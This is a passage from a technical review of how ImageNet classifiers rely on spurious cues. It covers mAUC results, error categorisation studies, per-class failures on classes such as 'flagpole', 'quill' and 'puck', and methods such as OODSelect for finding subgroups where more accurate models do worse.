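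Image resolution had a more consistent effect. Neuhaus and colleagues report results for VOLO-D5, ViT-B and the CLIP-trained ConvNeXt-L at two resolutions each. Accuracy improved at the higher resolution in all three cases, and mAUC rose by 0.019 for VOLO-D5, 0.024 for ViT-B and 0.021 for ConvNeXt-L. A likely reason is that small or thin objects, such as a flagpole, are easier to detect with more pixels. That would raise mAUC even if a flag alone still counted just as much as evidence of a flagpole.

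Transformers have no clear advantage over convolutional networks. The transformer VOLO-D5 has the best mAUC of the models trained only on ImageNet-1k, but it is also the most accurate of them. After ImageNet-21k pre-training, the convolutional ConvNeXtV2-H has an mAUC of 0.919 and the transformer BEiT-L has 0.921, and their accuracies are nearly identical.

### The errors that remain

mAUC covers 100 chosen cues. Another approach is to take the ordinary validation images, look at the mistakes that a model still makes, and ask how many of them come from spurious features. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, did this by hand for two of the best models of the time. The first, ViT-3B, is a transformer with three billion parameters and an accuracy of 89.5%. The second, Greedy Soups, combines the weights of several fine-tuned networks and reaches 90.9%.

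Researchers have listed every ImageNet class that appears in each of 20,000 validation images. *Multi-label accuracy* accepts any of these classes as a correct answer. ViT-3B made 676 apparent errors on these images by this standard. A panel of five reviewers examined all of them and decided that 298 were correct answers, unclear cases or problems with the label, which left 378 real mistakes. Greedy Soups made 249. On a subset of 1,000 images, Greedy Soups had a multi-label accuracy of 98.6%, compared with 97.4% for the best human expert.

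The panel sorted the real mistakes into four categories. Most were *fine-grained* errors, such as confusing two dog breeds. Some were fine-grained errors about an object that has no ImageNet class, as when ViT-3B classified a chinchilla as a hamster. A few involved an unusual example of the labelled class. The rest came from *spurious correlation*, as when the model predicted "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer.

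| | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Real mistakes | 378 | 249 |
| Spurious mistakes | 52 | 32 |
| Spurious share of mistakes | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Share that people would find obviously wrong | 40.7% | 35.7% |

Greedy Soups, the more accurate model, made 20 fewer spurious mistakes than ViT-3B, a drop of 38%. Other mistakes fell at about the same rate, so the spurious share of all mistakes barely changed. Vasudevan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models in the mix of mistake categories or in their severity. Before the panel reviewed Greedy Soups' new answers, the model had corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes and made 170 on images that ViT-3B had got right.

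To see where spurious mistakes came from, the researchers looked up the ten training images that ViT-3B represented most similarly to each misclassified image. For a mistake involving "dishwasher", eight of the ten showed piles of dishes with no dishwasher in view. The model also classified a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel, and all ten similar images showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the validation set stood upright or was outdoors. Both mistakes are consistent with the model having learned the typical setting of a class, although similar training images do not prove that it did.

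The category is also fairly loose, because the reviewers used it both when the predicted object was absent but the surroundings might have suggested it, and when the prediction was neither visually nor semantically close to the true answer. Some of the 52 mistakes may therefore not come from any identifiable cue.

### Error types in 962 models

A panel can only review a few models. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts errors into similar categories, and they ran it on 962 models, from AlexNet of 2012 to networks pre-trained on billions of images. The program tries the mildest explanation first and stops at the first one that fits:

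1. The answer means the same as the label or includes it. An African elephant is also a "tusker".
2. The answer names another object in the picture.
3. The answer and a correct label belong to the same one of 161 groups of similar classes.
4. The picture shows something similar to the answer that has no ImageNet class of its own.
5. The picture is on the list of untypical examples that Vasudevan and colleagues drew up.
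6. The answer often appears together with a class that is in the picture. This counts as a spurious correlation.
7. Nothing fits, and the program records a severe *model failure*.

Steps 1 and 2 remove answers that are not really wrong, so the later steps deal only with answers that count as errors under multi-label accuracy. For step 6, the researchers took 6,622 images that had more than one correct label and were not among their test images. They listed every pair of classes that occurred together, then dropped pairs of similar classes and pairs that occurred only once, which left 1,019 pairs. If a picture shows a ski mask and an alp and the model answers "ski", the program classifies the error as spurious because skis often appear with one of the two.

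More accurate models made fewer errors, and a smaller share of those errors were severe failures, which the program could not explain. For artifacts (human-made objects), this share fell about three times as fast once top-1 accuracy had passed 80%. In the best models, the program could explain up to 85% of all multi-label errors. The pattern also held on ImageNet-A, a much harder test set. Peychev and colleagues conclude that both top-1 and multi-label accuracy understate how much models have improved.

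Among models with the same multi-label accuracy, those trained on more images had somewhat fewer severe failures and more fine-grained errors, which suggests that they at least recognised the right kind of object. At a given accuracy, architecture and parameter count made little difference to the mix of errors.

The share of errors due to spurious correlations, however, stayed roughly constant for organisms. For artifacts, it rose with accuracy, and rose faster among the best models, where it reached 15% and made spurious correlation the second most common type of error.

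The share of errors that are spurious can rise while the number of spurious errors falls. If the share rises from 10% to 15%, the number still falls whenever total errors drop by more than a third. Models with 97% multi-label accuracy make half as many errors as models with 94%. The rising share means that spurious errors on artifacts are decreasing more slowly than other errors, so it does not show that models depend more on spurious cues.

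The program may also misidentify which errors are due to spurious correlations. Peychev and colleagues compared it with the expert panel and found good overall agreement: 73% of the errors it explained for ViT-3B and 74% for Greedy Soups. But this mostly reflects agreement on fine-grained errors, which are common. Of the 52 ViT-3B errors that the experts attributed to spurious correlations, the program classified only seven the same way, and it added 24 that the experts had placed in other categories. For Greedy Soups, the two agreed on eight of 32.

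One cause of the mismatch is that step 6 can only detect a cue that is itself one of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-1k has no class for bird feeders, so if a model answered "hummingbird" because of a feeder, the program would have no pair to match. Such an error would probably be counted as a severe failure, the category that received 23 of the 52 mistakes. The result on severe failures may therefore be better evidence about spurious features than the result for the category named after them, and it is the more encouraging of the two.

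Vasudevan and colleagues did not find that the stronger of their two models had fixed obvious mistakes first, which seems to conflict with the fall in severe failures. This may be because they compared two models only 1.4 points apart, while Peychev and colleagues looked at the whole history of the field. A small test by Vasudevan and colleagues supports the finding that severe failures fall over that longer range. They collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made an obvious mistake. Most older networks, from AlexNet to the ResNets, got between 10 and 25 of them right. The fine-tuned version of CoCa, which has an accuracy of 91.0% and was not used to select the images, got 42 right.

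### Accuracy with and without the usual cue

Counting errors misses the images where a cue helps the model answer correctly. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) compares these images with others of the same class in which the cue is weak or absent. For "otter", for example, the cue is water, so the informative images are those of otters on land.

They started from the 630 spurious features in 357 classes that came out of the Salient ImageNet project. Each feature corresponds to one of the numbers that an adversarially robust ResNet50 computes before its final layer. The *spuriosity* of an image *x* for a class *c* is the average strength of the class's spurious features in that image:

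$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here *S*(*c*) is the set of spurious features for class *c*, and *r<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the value of feature *i* in image *x*. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are calculated from images of the same class and put all features on a common scale. Suppose "otter" had two spurious features, water and reeds. If an image's water feature were two standard deviations above the class mean and its reed feature half a standard deviation below, its spuriosity would be (2 − 0.5)/2, or 0.75.

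The researchers ranked the 50 validation images of each class in this way and measured the accuracy of 89 models on the ten highest and the ten lowest. They call the difference in accuracy the *spurious gap*. Averaged over the classes, every model was 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the low-spuriosity images. These images do show the labelled object, so the gap reflects objects that models miss when the usual surroundings are absent.

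The two accuracies were strongly correlated across the models. A model that did better on otters in water usually did better on otters on land too, so higher accuracy did not come only from exploiting the cue better. This is probably the best evidence in the study for trusting accuracy, but it does not show that dependence on the cue has ended. The gap narrows only if accuracy rises faster on the low-spuriosity images than on the others, and none of the 89 models had closed it.

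When one model relied on the background in a class, the others usually did too. Wang and colleagues also computed the correlation between each pair of models' gaps across the 357 classes, and the average was 0.69. The gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between models. The researchers conclude that the training data influences which cues a model picks up much more than the architecture or training method does.

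Some of this agreement could come from the choice of images, since all models were tested on the same 20 per class. Each group has only ten images, so one image changes its accuracy by 10 percentage points. If several of a class's low-spuriosity images are blurred or badly cropped, every model will have a large gap for that class, regardless of what it has learned about the background. Images without the usual setting may also be harder in other ways, such as showing the animal in an unusual position. The correlation of 0.69 is therefore good evidence that the same images are difficult for different models, but weaker evidence that the models rely on the same cues.

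In 15.7% of the classes the average gap was negative, so models did better without the cue. The gap was most negative for "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on high-spuriosity images. Those images show most of a car, and models tend to predict one of the car classes. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-spuriosity images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-spuriosity images. Many of these apparent failures are therefore reasonable predictions that do not match the single label. They also lower the average gap, so the gap in the other classes is typically larger than the average.

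### A newer comparison with swapped backgrounds

The most recent large comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025), covers 326 models and uses a different measure, *object focus*. It replaces an object's background with one from a different class and records how far accuracy drops. The smaller the drop, the higher the model's object focus, up to a maximum of 1.

Object focus rose with accuracy across the 326 models. A ResNet50 with 76% accuracy had an object focus of 0.93, and a base-sized model from EVA-02, the family at the top of the current ImageNet leaderboard, had 0.97 at 88% accuracy. The drop due to a misleading background was less than half as large for the newer model. More accurate models also had a smaller spread between classes. Some of that is unavoidable, because the results for different classes have less room to differ as the average approaches 100%.

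The study also compared groups of matched models, which gives some idea of what lies behind the trend:

| Change | Matched models | Accuracy | Object focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k, convolutional networks | 14 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.95 |
| ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k, transformers | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
| Pre-training without labels, then full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.95 |
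| Pre-training without labels, then training of the final layer only | 13 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.88 |
| Vision-language model instead of a standard one | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.93 |

The gain from ImageNet-21k is in the same direction as the mAUC results, but it is small and not statistically significant in either row. The gain from label-free pre-training followed by full fine-tuning is significant. Fine-tuning seems to help here, although it usually lowered mAUC. The two findings are compatible because Hesse and colleagues compare the fine-tuned network with a standard one, while Neuhaus and colleagues compare it with the same network before fine-tuning. Vision-language models, which match images with text, had the same object focus despite being seven points less accurate, so lower accuracy does not always mean lower object focus. Transformers did slightly better than convolutional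 networks of similar size, with 0.93 against 0.92, an advantage that does not appear in mAUC.

Hesse and colleagues warn that such measures are only proxies and that a different test of the same quality could lead to a different conclusion. Object focus, for example, tests reliance on backgrounds, so it would miss a spurious cue that stays with the object when the background changes, such as a hand holding the object.

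### Accuracy, data and scale rise together

These comparisons are all observational. The most accurate models usually have more parameters and more training images, often take higher-resolution images, and are trained with the latest methods. Any of these differences could produce a correlation with accuracy. The matched pairs in the mAUC table suggest that training data matters most, because pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised mAUC by far more than accuracy alone would predict, while making a model larger without changing its data often had no effect on mAUC.

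Even those pairs are not controlled experiments, because the two versions of a network can differ in training length, resolution or how developers vary the training images. The difference between ResNet50 and ResNet101 indicates that such choices can have large effects. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), which removed one image patch at a time, likewise found that models with the same architecture can rely on spurious parts of the image to substantially different degrees, depending on how developers trained them. This qualifies the conclusion of Wang and colleagues. The data may largely determine which classes have a spurious cue, but the training method still affects how strongly a model uses it.

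The 962 networks also provide far fewer than 962 independent observations, because many are variants of a few designs trained on the same dozen collections. If a popular family had an unusual error pattern, that pattern would appear dozens of times.

A trend across existing models also doesn't reliably predict the effect of any single improvement. A developer who raises accuracy by two points may have added data with useful labels, increased the resolution, or fitted the model more closely to the habits of ImageNet's photographers. Adding the data would probably reduce dependence on a feeder or a flag, while fitting those habits more closely could increase it. DeiT3-S, for example, became more accurate through ImageNet-21k pre-training, but its mAUC fell slightly.

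There is less evidence about the newest models. The highest accuracy in the table of Neuhaus and colleagues is 89.8%, more than a percentage point below the best current result, and later work has mostly reused parts of their test for other purposes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used seven of the classes to check a method for editing a network. *SpurLens* (2025) reused the list of 100 classes to test multimodal chat models, but looked for new cues and scored them differently. Models trained on web data may also rely on different cues. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* points out that most test sets contain the cues that ImageNet-trained models rely on, so a CLIP model can do well on them and still depend on regularities in its own training images.

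## The classes on which strong models still fail

Neuhaus and colleagues regard the general rise in mAUC as progress, but their class-wise results show that strong models still depend on spurious features in some classes, most clearly "flagpole", "quill" and "puck".

### How low the worst classes are

The researchers charted the AUC of two adversarially robust ResNet50s and three versions of ViT-B on each of the 100 classes. The ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k has an accuracy of 86.0% and an mAUC of 0.917, close to the best values for any model with 1,000 classes.

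After fine-tuning, classes such as "bakery", "flagpole", "wing" and "pole" remain difficult and can have an AUC as low as 0.5. Neuhaus and colleagues do not say which model this AUC came from, but this ViT-B is the only fine-tuned network in their charts. The cues are shopfronts for "bakery", US flags for "flagpole", clouds seen from above for "wing", and people with bare arms or legs for "pole". "Bookshop", which shares the shopfront cue, also remains strongly affected.

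The mean limits how many classes can be this bad. With an mAUC of 0.917, the 100 classes fall short of a perfect AUC of 1 by a total of 8.3. Each class at 0.5 or below accounts for at least 0.5 of that total, so there can be at most 16 such classes. If exactly four were at 0.5, the other 96 would average 0.934.

The worst classes have also improved. The robust ResNet50 scores 0.246 for "Band Aid", 0.279 for "flagpole" and 0.332 for "bookshop", so its worst-class AUC is 0.246 or lower. The fine-tuned ViT-B's worst-class AUC is much higher, at about 0.5, but that is still only chance level, while its mean AUC is above 0.9. Five networks are too few to tell whether worst-class AUC rises steadily with accuracy.

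### What an AUC of 0.5 means

With an AUC of 0.5, a random validation image of a flagpole has only a 50% chance of getting a higher "flagpole" probability than a random cue-only image of a flag.

The model could give both the flags and the flagpoles "flagpole" probabilities near 1, or both near 0, so this result does not mean that it labels half of the flags "flagpole" or recognises half of the flagpoles. The comparison includes no images of dogs or teapots, so it also does not measure how well the model separates flagpoles from them.

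An AUC of 0.5 does not even prove that the model ignores poles. Suppose a US flag adds 4 to the "flagpole" logit, a pole adds 3, and all other classes together add e² to the softmax sum:

| Photograph | Logit for "flagpole" | Probability of "flagpole" |
|---|---|---|
| US flag on a pole | 7 | 0.99 |
| US flag without a pole | 4 | 0.88 |
| Pole without a US flag | 3 | 0.73 |

If half of the validation images show a US flag on a pole and the other half show a pole without one, the AUC is exactly 0.5, because the first half score above every cue-only image and the second half score below every one. The model responds to poles and labels every real flagpole correctly, but it fails because the flag raises its score more than the pole does.

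An AUC of 0.5 is therefore evidence that a model depends heavily on the cue, but not that it makes no use of the object. It is still a poor result because, as Neuhaus and colleagues point out, an AUC of 1 should be easy to reach when none of the cue-only images contains the object.

### Flagpole

ImageNet-1k has a class for flagpoles but none for flags, while ImageNet-21k has both. If the missing label were the only problem, a model trained on ImageNet-21k should have little trouble with photographs of flags.

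The ViT-B with all 21,000 classes scores much better on "flagpole" than the versions with 1,000 classes. Part of that gain may come from the extra classes, because "flag" can take probability away from "flagpole". But Neuhaus and colleagues report that even the models with 21,000 classes have a low AUC on this class, so a separate "flag" label reduces the confusion but doesn't remove it.

One possible reason is that each ImageNet-21k image has a single label. A photograph of a flag on a pole may be labeled as either one, so the training images for the two classes probably look much alike. The model then has little information about which part of the image each label refers to.

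### Quill

The spurious cue for "quill" is handwritten text. Neuhaus and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt-L that was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, with an accuracy of 87.0%. The model's AUC for "quill" is 0.93, slightly above its mAUC of 0.910, so this class cannot be identified as a problem from its AUC.

Yet the model labels most of the cue-only images "quill". The share is 71% in the paper's text and 76% in a figure caption. The figure shows the top predictions for all 75 images, and "quill" ranks first for 62 of them (83%), by a count made for this reference. All three percentages are far too high for a model that supposedly separates quills from handwriting well.

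The printed probabilities explain how both results can be true. The median "quill" probability for these images is 0.44, and only three images exceed 0.9. A photograph of a real quill with a "quill" probability of 0.95 would rank above nearly all of them. But 0.44 is usually enough to make "quill" the top prediction, because the rest of the probability is divided among "book jacket", "fountain pen", "envelope" and hundreds of other classes.

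A threshold of 0.9 for "quill" would prevent nearly all of these mistakes, at the price of some real quills.

### Puck

For "puck", where the cue is ice hockey players, the AUC is 0.69 and the model labels all 75 cue-only images "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues do not name the model, but they report this result directly after the one for ConvNeXt-L. They explain that the puck is very small or not visible in the photographs, while the players and the edge of the rink fill the picture, and they conclude that the model has never learned the object.

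Moayeri, Singla and Feizi reached a similar view of this class by a different method in *Hard ImageNet*. They studied 15 classes, including "hockey puck", for which all five features examined in the Salient ImageNet search were spurious. Workers outlined the objects in these classes, and the outlines showed that the objects were smaller and further from the centre than those in more typical ImageNet classes. The standard preparation of test images, which resizes a photograph and keeps only its centre, sometimes removed the object completely.

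Training does little to make a model rely on the puck itself, because hockey players are much easier to detect and ImageNet-1k has no class for them. A model that predicts "puck" whenever it detects players is almost never wrong in training.

A model that responds only to players would have an AUC of 0.5 if players appeared equally clearly in both sets of images. The AUC here is 0.69, so the model may detect a puck in some photographs, or the validation images may be more typical hockey scenes than the cue-only ones. The result fits the claim that the model never learned to recognize the puck, but does not prove it.

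### Could the worst class be a product of noise?

Each class-wise AUC comes from only 50 validation images and 75 cue-only images, so chance has some effect. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, the true AUC is 0.5 and the standard error of the measured value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{50+75+1}{12\cdot 50\cdot 75}} \approx 0.053$$

A measured AUC of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a true value between about 0.40 and 0.60, but not with 0.92. If the true AUC were 0.92, the standard error would be about 0.03 by a common approximation, so a measurement of 0.5 would be about 15 standard errors too low.

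Picking out the lowest of 100 measured AUCs exaggerates how poorly the model does on that class. If every class had a true AUC of 0.92, the lowest measured value would be around 0.85, so this effect is much too small to produce a value of 0.5. It matters more when ranking the worst classes. If five classes all had a true AUC of 0.55, the lowest would typically measure about 0.49, so the exact order of "bakery", "flagpole", "wing" and "pole" means little.

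These calculations assume that the photographs are independent. If several come from the same photographer or hockey match, the true uncertainty is larger. Solving this requires new photographs rather than more models, because any peculiarity of the current photographs affects every model tested on them.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, ran a check of this kind for backgrounds on 40 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background, used half of the classifiers to find the hardest way of pairing them, and tested that pairing on the other half. On the original photographs, the hardest pairing lowered accuracy by 7.4 points compared with random pairings, but after allowing for the search through all possible pairings, Li judged this result too uncertain to count.

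On new photographs the drop was 6.6 points, from 50.3% to 43.7%, which met the study's standard. This is the average for the 14 held-out classifiers whose accuracy barely changed when Li pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds. Most of the drop came from two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. The study does not confirm the result for "flagpole", because Li's images show the object in an unusual place, while cue-only images leave it out. It does show that a worst case can be partly due to selection and still persist with new models and photographs.

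A different test of missing objects also gives some support. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that ConvNeXt-B still named certain classes accurately when the main object was missing. These include "snorkel", "gondola" and "potter's wheel", which are also in Spurious ImageNet. The overlap is not fully independent evidence, because ConvNeXt-B was one of the four models used to filter the Spurious ImageNet photographs.

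### Is the model simply forced to choose?

An ordinary classifier has to pick one of its 1,000 classes, so some of its errors on cue-only images are unavoidable. Every class is wrong for a flag without a pole, though "flagpole" is arguably the least bad. The same is true of a page of handwriting, which has no class of its own.

For example, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten flag photographs without any filter, and the robust ResNet50 called seven of them "flagpole". When they removed the known spurious components from the model's class scores, five of the seven became "parachute", one "Windsor tie" and one "bow tie". This is hardly an improvement for someone who looks only at the top answer.

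But the short list of classes cannot explain an AUC of 0.5. Even if a model has to call a flag "flagpole", it can still give a higher "flagpole" probability to photographs that really show a flagpole. It also doesn't have to be confident, because it can spread the probability over many classes, yet the robust ResNet50 gave "flagpole" an average probability of 0.70 across the ten photographs. The bees on a feeder are an even clearer case, because the correct class was on the list and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird".

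Another way to test the objection is to let the model decline to answer. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treated the cue-only images as outliers that a ResNet-50 should reject. They compared 12 ways of scoring how well an image fits the known classes. For each one, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of the images that really belonged to the 100 classes, then counted how many cue-only images also passed:

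| Score | Cue-only images accepted |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 74.1% |
| Distance to class prototypes, adjusted for spurious features (their own method) | 58.0% |
| Comparison with stored features of each class (SHE, the best result) | 52.6% |

Even with the best score, more than half of the cue-only images passed as members of a known class. The network is older, and a stronger model might reject more of them. A stricter threshold would also reject more, but it would reject more real objects too. Still, a "none of these" option does not by itself solve the problem.

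Some chat models that accept images still report pucks that are not there, even though they do not have to choose from 1,000 labels. *SpurLens* removed the parts of each image that contained the puck, then compared images with and without related objects. Three models wrongly reported a puck 17 to 18 percentage points more often when a goalie stick or a goal net was present. These were the largest gaps among the cues that the method found, so they are probably somewhat too high.

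### Are the labels at fault?

Wrong labels in the validation set are unlikely to explain the AUC for "flagpole" on their own, because it would take a great many of them to lower an AUC to 0.5. Suppose a model recognises flagpoles perfectly and ignores flags. If it ranks the mislabelled images randomly against the cue-only ones, its AUC falls to 0.5 only if all 50 of the class's validation images are mislabelled. If it ranks every mislabelled image below every cue-only image, 25 mislabelled images are enough. An average class has far fewer than 25.

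The explanation is more plausible for "puck". An AUC of 0.69 would require between 16 and 31 validation images without a visible puck, which is possible because the puck is so often hidden or cropped out. But the model also classified all 75 cue-only images as "puck", although two people had checked that none of them contained one, and that result does not depend on the validation images.

"Bakery" is a less clear example of a spurious cue than "flagpole" or "quill". Unlike the flag on a flagpole, the shopfront is part of the object being labeled, so it is harder to separate the object from its surroundings. A model that confuses bakeries with other shops is still making a mistake, perhaps because it overlooks the bread in the window or the words on the sign.

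The dataset is probably responsible for many of these failures. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* found that many of the same classes had the highest spuriosity scores in three differently trained transformers. It lists inconsistent labels, secondary objects, small objects and similar classes as contributing factors. Neuhaus and colleagues also blame the training set more than the classifiers. Knowing this helps anyone trying to fix the problem, but a model that learned to depend on a cue because of poor data still depends on it.

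### Does a rare cue matter in use?

A cue that rarely appears without its object in ImageNet can often appear without it elsewhere. For example, ImageNet has many quills and few pages of handwriting without one, while most photo collections have few quills and many such pages.

Let *o* be the share of photographs that show the object, *r* the share of those that the model labels correctly, *c* the share that show only the cue, and *f* the share of those that the model mislabels. Ignoring mistakes on all other photographs, the share of the model's answers for this class that are correct is

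$$\frac{o\,r}{o\,r + c\,f}$$

Suppose one photograph in 10,000 shows a quill and one in 100 shows handwriting without a quill. If the model finds 90% of the quills and also labels 71% of the handwriting photographs "quill", only about 1.3% of its "quill" answers are correct.

That figure is too pessimistic, because the 71% comes from photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues chose partly because other classifiers got them wrong. If the rate for ordinary handwriting were a tenth as high, about 11% of the "quill" answers would be correct, which is still too few to be useful to anyone searching for pictures of quills.

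The same formula shows that a cue does little harm when *c* is no larger than *o*. Even a model that mislabels half of the cue-only images is then right about two times in three. For example, photographs of clouds from above are uncommon in most collections, and many of them do show an aircraft wing. How much a failure matters therefore depends on how common the cue is compared with the object, which neither ImageNet accuracy nor mAUC measures.

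### Mean, minimum or rate of false predictions

The mean is the best of these summaries for comparing training methods. If the standard error for each class is about 0.03, the standard error of mAUC is only about 0.003, so mAUC can reveal differences too small to detect in a single class. It is also reasonable for a user who encounters all 100 classes equally often and accepts that gains on some offset losses on others.

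The claim that a model no longer depends on spurious features is about every class, so one clear counterexample refutes it. This makes the minimum across classes the right summary for that claim. However, the minimum has serious drawbacks as a score for ranking models, because it depends on one noisy value and tends to fall as researchers test more classes, even if the model stays the same.

Worst-class accuracy can also stay at zero even when a model improves on most of its weakest classes. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023) reports a version of CLIP with an overall ImageNet accuracy of 64.06% and an accuracy of zero on ten classes. If a new version fixed nine of the ten, its worst-class accuracy would still be zero. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) reports the average accuracy of the ten lowest classes on a smaller dataset, because the accuracy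 of the single worst class was usually close to zero.

This compromise would also work for Spurious ImageNet. The table applies four summaries to the earlier example of two models with the same mAUC. Model A has an AUC of 0.94 in 95 classes and 0.50 in the other five, and Model B has 0.918 in every class.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.900 | 0.918 |
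| Mean of the ten lowest classes | 0.720 | 0.918 |
| Lowest class | 0.500 | 0.918 |

The harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values, is nearly the same for the two models. The average of the ten lowest-scoring classes shows the problem clearly and is less sensitive to chance than the minimum.

None of these averages would reveal the failure on "quill", because they are all computed from AUC. The share of cue-only images that a model assigns to the class is more informative for a user who takes the model's top answer. Wrong labels in the validation images cannot affect this share. But it depends on how researchers chose the cue-only images, and it can improve when a model merely replaces "flagpole" with "parachute". Reporting it next to the AUC for each class would show whether a model confuses the cue with the object, as with "flagpole", or mostly ranks images of the object above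 cue-only images but still gives the wrong answer, as with "quill".

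## Groups of images on which more accurate models do worse

Researchers could find the failures on "flagpole", "quill" and "puck" because they already knew the class and the cue. A cue may also mislead models on images that nobody has labelled as a group, such as photos of animals at night. Models can do worse on such a group even as their overall accuracy rises. Researchers disagree about how common such groups are, largely because of a pattern called *accuracy on the line*.

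### Accuracy on the line

Studies of this pattern measure each model's accuracy on familiar data (held-out images from the same source as the training images) and on shifted data (images of the same classes from a different source).

Taori and colleagues compared the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet models on ImageNet with their accuracy on new test sets. ImageNet accuracy explained almost all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² rounded to 1.00), a test set whose makers repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, r² was 0.95. Models scored lower on the new images, but those that did better on ImageNet nearly always did better there too. Few models did much better than this trend predicted. The main exceptions had trained on far more data, and they beat the prediction by only about one or two percentage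 points on these test sets.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and several other tasks. They found that the points lie closest to a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

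Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* and *b* are constants for each pair of datasets. The fit was very good even for satellite photographs (R² = 0.984), where shifted accuracy was the accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst. For these photographs, accuracy in the worst region rose along with average accuracy.

Researchers found lines that slope upwards, and many took this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. If models gained much of their accuracy on familiar data from cues that mislead on shifted data, the models that used those cues most would score highest on familiar data and lowest on shifted data, and the lines would slope downwards.

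The largest search for cases where more accurate models do worse on shifted data is *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022), which fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. In some pairs, models with higher accuracy on the familiar data also had higher accuracy on the shifted data. In others, models with the same familiar accuracy had very different shifted accuracies, all models failed on the shifted data, or the two accuracies had no clear relationship. No pair showed shifted accuracy falling as familiar accuracy rose. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that maximising familiar accuracy is still a good way to maximise shifted accuracy.

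Miller and colleagues had also found exceptions to the rising line. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on slides from a new one. In a simplified mathematical setting, they proved that the two accuracies follow a line if the data shift in a random direction unrelated to the models. The proof doesn't apply if someone chooses the direction with knowledge of the models, which is one reason a line can fail. A test that targets cues the models have learned is closer to this second case, so a good fit on ImageNetV2 is little evidence of how models will do on photographs of empty feeders.

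### How a total can hide a reversal

A rising line also describes only the total over all shifted images. Suppose a test set has 800 ordinary images and 200 on which a cue is misleading, and model B relies on the cue more than model A does.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 800 ordinary images | 600 (75%) | 720 (90%) |
| Correct on 200 images with a misleading cue | 100 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
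| Correct in total | 700 (70%) | 780 (78%) |

Model B is eight points more accurate overall but 20 points less accurate on images where the cue misleads. It gains 15 points on ordinary images, so it stays ahead overall until the misleading images make up about 43% of the test set. A plot of many such models would show a rising line. A rising line is therefore evidence that misleading images are a minority or that their effect is mild, but it does not rule them out.

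*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports real results of this kind from text classification, where the cue was an actor who tended to appear with one label. It compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that discourages a model from using patterns that hold in only some of its training data. Ordinary training was more accurate on texts without the cue (0.759 against 0.716) and on texts where the cue pointed to the right label (0.870 against 0.726), but less accurate on texts where the cue pointed to the wrong label (0.574 against 0.671). If the three groups were equally large, ordinary training would be more accurate overall (0.734 against 0.704).

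### How OODSelect looks for such groups

In these examples, someone had already marked the images with a misleading cue. Most datasets have no such marks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method called OODSelect that looks for the images using only the models' right and wrong answers. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning shifted data.)

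The method starts from a table with one row per model and one column per shifted image. An entry is 1 if the model classifies the image correctly and 0 if it does not. This is a small invented example:

| Familiar accuracy of model | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
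| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Over all six images, the total rises with familiar accuracy. On images 5 and 6 alone it falls, from two to one to zero.

OODSelect searches for such a subset in a table with thousands of rows and columns. Let *Z* be the table, *a* the list of the models' familiar accuracies, and *s* a list with a 1 for each selected image and a 0 for each of the others. For a chosen subset size *S*, the method looks for

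$$\min_{s}\ \operatorname{corr}\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(a),\ \Phi^{-1}\big(Zs/S\big)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j s_j = S$$

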